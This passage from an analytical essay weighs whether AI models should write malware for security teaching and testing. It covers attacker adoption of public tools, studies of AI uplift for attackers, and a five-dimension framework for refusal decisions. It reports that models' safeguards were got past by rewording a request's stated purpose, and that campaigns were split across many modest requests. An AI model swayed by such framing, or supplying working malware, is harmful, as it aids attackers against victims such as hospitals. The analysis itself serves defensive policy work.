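Attackers ranging from petty criminals to government agencies used the tools. The most widely used were remote-access tools and libraries for loading code into memory, a category that overlaps with process injection. Tools for stealing credentials were less popular, which Litvak attributed to better ones being available on criminal forums.

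Litvak sorted the attackers into three groups. The least skilled copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. A more capable group, mostly criminals, understood the tools and customised them. The most sophisticated built the tools into their own toolsets or used them selectively. Turla, a state-linked group, began intrusions with a common free toolkit, so a failed attempt left little to identify the group.

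He also found that attackers rarely used tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even when those tools were obviously powerful.

The study gives some support to people who favour release. Because attackers reused public code, Litvak could write signatures for it, and Intezer found many samples of tools from the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any product had detected.

But Litvak's study measured adoption, which doesn't show what the attackers would have done without the tools. He chose leading projects, so the results are weak evidence of how widely attackers adopt a typical release. Searching for shared code also misses attackers who copied only the idea. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits of public tools was still missing. He had particular doubts about remote-access tools, because they contain nearly everything an intruder needs.

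Attackers still use such tools. Elastic, a security company, reported in 2024 that the tools accounted for about 54% of the malware alerts it observed. That figure probably overstates their share of attacks, because security products recognise well-known tools easily and authorised tests can also raise alerts. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, made up about half of the offensive tools the company detected that year.

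The history therefore supports the premise that comparable code is public, but it weakens the conclusion people draw from it. If attackers adopt convenient code whenever somebody publishes it, one more convenient source could matter. And if they leave powerful tools unused because they don't understand them, a model that can explain, adapt and repair those tools removes that obstacle. Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at IBM, makes this argument in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Published techniques used to take skill and practice to carry out, which gave defenders time, and he thinks models are shortening that time.

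Two studies from the research organisation RAND examine how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants generally struggled even with AI assistance, and the improvement from that assistance was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then compared agents from April 2026 with human performance. They concluded that these agents made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The second study is better evidence about current models, but an agent's test performance is only a rough guide to how many more people will carry out attacks.

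### The case against writing them

Opponents argue that a model adds speed and variety to what public code already offers, and can make a program to fit a particular purpose. A provider can't check whether that purpose is really training. If teachers can also cover most lessons without new malware, letting models write it adds risk for little benefit.

Speed and variety are the weaker part of this argument, because attackers and testers had both before language models. Meatpistol, a tool by two members of Salesforce's offensive security team, reportedly cut the time needed to produce a new form of malicious implant from days to seconds. The team planned to publish the code, but a Salesforce executive told them not to. Santa Clara University uses the tool as a case study in ethics. Hortea and colleagues deliberately varied the programs they generated, but one signature matched all of them.

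The argument that a model can tailor a program to one intrusion is harder to dismiss. Security companies can study a public tool and write signatures for it, but a program written for one intrusion may match no existing signature, like the script in Huntress's case. Defenders can answer that the program's behaviour still appears in telemetry, though this helps only organisations that collect telemetry and have someone to read it.

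It is hard to check a requester's purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions. All three refused one request and complied with the other. An introduction is easy to write, so a safeguard that depends on it mostly stops attackers who haven't thought to write a good one.

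Checking who is asking works better, but it still doesn't show what the person will do with the code. Supporters could add that a bookshop can't check its customers' purposes either, and nobody thinks it should therefore stop selling textbooks on malware. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a textbook, can also write and correct the user's program.

The need for new malware depends on the lesson. Recordings, captured samples and harmless injection tests cover much of what students need, and Ford and Allen taught a whole course without letting students write malware.

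These materials can't fully show how well a product or an analyst handles a complete malicious program that nobody has seen before. Product testers and researchers need to know this, and Hortea and colleagues could not have measured variation without generating the programs. The premise is therefore much stronger for classroom teaching than for testing and research.

Opponents also assume that refusing reduces the risk, but refusing reduces it less if attackers switch to open-weight models. And a small benefit to each defender can add up if there are many of them.

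### The framework of Linder and colleagues

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. Security experts wrote sample requests and rated them on several dimensions. They then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different decisions, and added or redefined dimensions until they found no more obvious cases. The final version has five dimensions.

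- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's total work that the model would do, from almost none to nearly all. If a request could serve several attacks, the highest share counts.
- Offensive risk is the expected harm if the person asking is an attacker. It ranges from negligible to catastrophic and takes account of how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely defenders are to notice.
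- Technical complexity is the expertise that a correct answer displays. An "apprentice" has about one to three years of experience in security, a "practitioner" three to ten and an "expert" more than ten. A simple answer gives an attacker little that a web search would not.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation, from negligible to essential.
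- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders would make such a request.

These distinctions can separate requests that ATT&CK classifies as the same technique. The researchers compare two such requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users, partly because such devices have weaker detection.

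The table applies the framework to four requests. The ratings are my own, and a reader with different experience could reasonably change several of them.

| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Defensive benefit | Legitimate frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how polymorphic malware works | Minimal | Negligible | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common |
| Write a rule that detects process injection | Almost none | Negligible | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common |
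| Produce imitation logs of an attack for an exercise | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Occasional |
| Write a working polymorphic sample that uses process injection | Meaningful | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite uncommon |

Imitation logs are rated low risk rather than negligible because somebody could plant them to mislead an investigation. The working sample's contribution is rated "meaningful" because it would do much of the technical work, though the attacker would still have to deliver and control it. The sample's risk could be higher than medium if it spread by itself or destroyed data.

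Linder and colleagues don't recommend a policy, but they give three examples. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. By that rule it would allow everything in the table except the working sample. (The imitation logs are slightly uncertain, because the paper also lists a low-risk request of moderate benefit that this policy refuses.)

The ratings given here to the working sample exactly match one of the paper's worked combinations, which only the most permissive of the three policies allows. If the benefit were significant and legitimate users asked for it quite often, two of the policies would allow it. With high risk, expert complexity and negligible benefit, none would.

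A provider's decision can therefore depend on ratings that are partly guesswork. The researchers call the frequency ratings highly subjective and think they should come from data on actual use. Their experts also disagreed about how much expertise one fairly standard task required.

The framework doesn't consider how often attackers make the same request, and the researchers suggest adding this. Suppose that attackers make up 1% of a model's security users and ask for a working sample in one of every 100 requests, while defenders do so in one of every 10,000. If both groups send the same number of requests per person, about half of the requests for working samples come from attackers. If both groups ask for detection rules equally often, only 1% of the requests for detection rules come from attackers.

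It also judges each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many modest requests. The researchers cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They consider their framework necessary but insufficient without monitoring across requests.

### Middle positions

A model could write harmless stand-ins, such as a process injection test that places code in another process and only displays a message. An attacker could replace the message, so the contribution to an attack may still be "meaningful" and the risk "medium". But defenders have much more use for such a test, and two of the three example policies allow it if its benefit is significant and the request is quite common. Libraries such as Atomic Red Team already include injection tests, so both the uplift and the need for a model are modest. The model would mainly save time by adapting tests to an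 organisation's own systems.

Stand-ins work less well for polymorphism, because a security product has no reason to flag a harmless program, however much its appearance changes.

A model can also give a partial answer, an option Linder and colleagues mention. If asked for a working sample, it could refuse to write one but explain the technique, describe the traces it leaves and write a detection rule. That would be enough for many students but few product testers.

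The maker of Cobalt Strike vets its buyers, which is a precedent for limiting working examples to verified users. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet in 2019 were still running cracked copies. scriptjunkie lists the general objection that if most professionals get an exemption, criminals will inevitably get access too, and the controls will then restrict only defenders.

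A model that runs on the provider's own computers is easier to protect than a program that customers install, because the provider can suspend an account, whereas a cracked program keeps working. However, the sample that a verified user receives is an ordinary file, which can leak as Cobalt Strike did. Verified access therefore restricts who can make new samples more effectively than it restricts who can obtain existing ones.

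Restricting access also disadvantages people who have no credentials yet. daniel-infosec defends restrictions by analogy with medicine, where anyone can buy some drugs but others require a prescription. He suggests that certain tools should go only to people who have shown technical and ethical competence. scriptjunkie includes the opposing argument that restrictions shut out underprivileged people who learn from shared code and publish their own work to show what they can do.

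Existing curated samples suit most teaching and don't require anyone to create new malware, but they can't represent malware that nobody has seen. A vetted team could fill part of this gap by having a model write a set of samples once, testing them in isolation and lending them to approved laboratories. Only that team, rather than every teacher, would then need access to the model's restricted abilities.

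Such a team could also follow Litvak's advice to developers of offensive tools. According to ZDNet, he suggested putting unusual values into the code so that defenders could recognise it easily. But a product might then recognise the unusual value and miss the technique, much as a product can detect the EICAR test file without detecting any virus. Teaching samples could carry such a marker, but samples for testing products would have to omit it and be more tightly controlled.

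Some of this restriction may happen anyway. Fussell expects leading offensive research to move into small, vetted groups, partly to keep it out of models' training data. He acknowledges that newcomers will find the field harder to enter and that security companies will have to replace public research with private partnerships.

### Disagreements about facts and about weighing harms

Several of the disagreements are about facts researchers could measure: how much more students learn from a working example than from a stand-in, what share of requests come from attackers, and how often an attack succeeds only because the attacker had a sample.

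As an invented example, suppose that a provider receives 1,000 requests for working samples, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. Each defender gains $50 more worth of learning from a working sample than from a stand-in, which comes to $49,500 across all defenders. A successful attack costs its victims $200,000 on average. Writing the samples does more good than harm if each attacker's sample has less than about a 2.5% chance of turning a failed attack into a successful one (49,500 / (10 × 200,000)). If stand-ins are nearly as good, so that the extra learning is worth only $5 per defender, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

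A small chance of an extreme loss also lowers the threshold sharply. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion, the average loss rises to about $1.2 million and the threshold falls from 2.5% to about 0.4%. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, so a provider that relies on an average of ordinary incidents could badly underestimate its expected loss.

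Even with all these figures, people could disagree about who should bear the risk. The organisations that gain most from working examples tend to have laboratories and trained staff, while the victims may be small companies or hospitals that have neither. Adding up dollars treats a victim's loss as equal to the same gain for one of these organisations. Someone who prioritises those least able to protect themselves would set a lower threshold, although a small company also benefits if its security supplier has better-trained analysts.

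People also disagree about responsibility. Some argue that a provider should count only the difference its answer makes, so code that an attacker could easily get elsewhere adds almost nothing to the harm. Others argue that writing malware for a criminal is wrong even if somebody else would have written it. Anthropic's draft scale for bypasses is closer to the first view, while its ban on malware development is closer to the second.

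While the facts remain uncertain, the choice of default determines who has to prove their case. Thompson's critics thought that anyone who wanted to restrict tools had to show that doing so would work. A provider that refuses to write working examples until it has better evidence puts that burden on defenders instead, who may struggle to show what they would have learned from code they never received.
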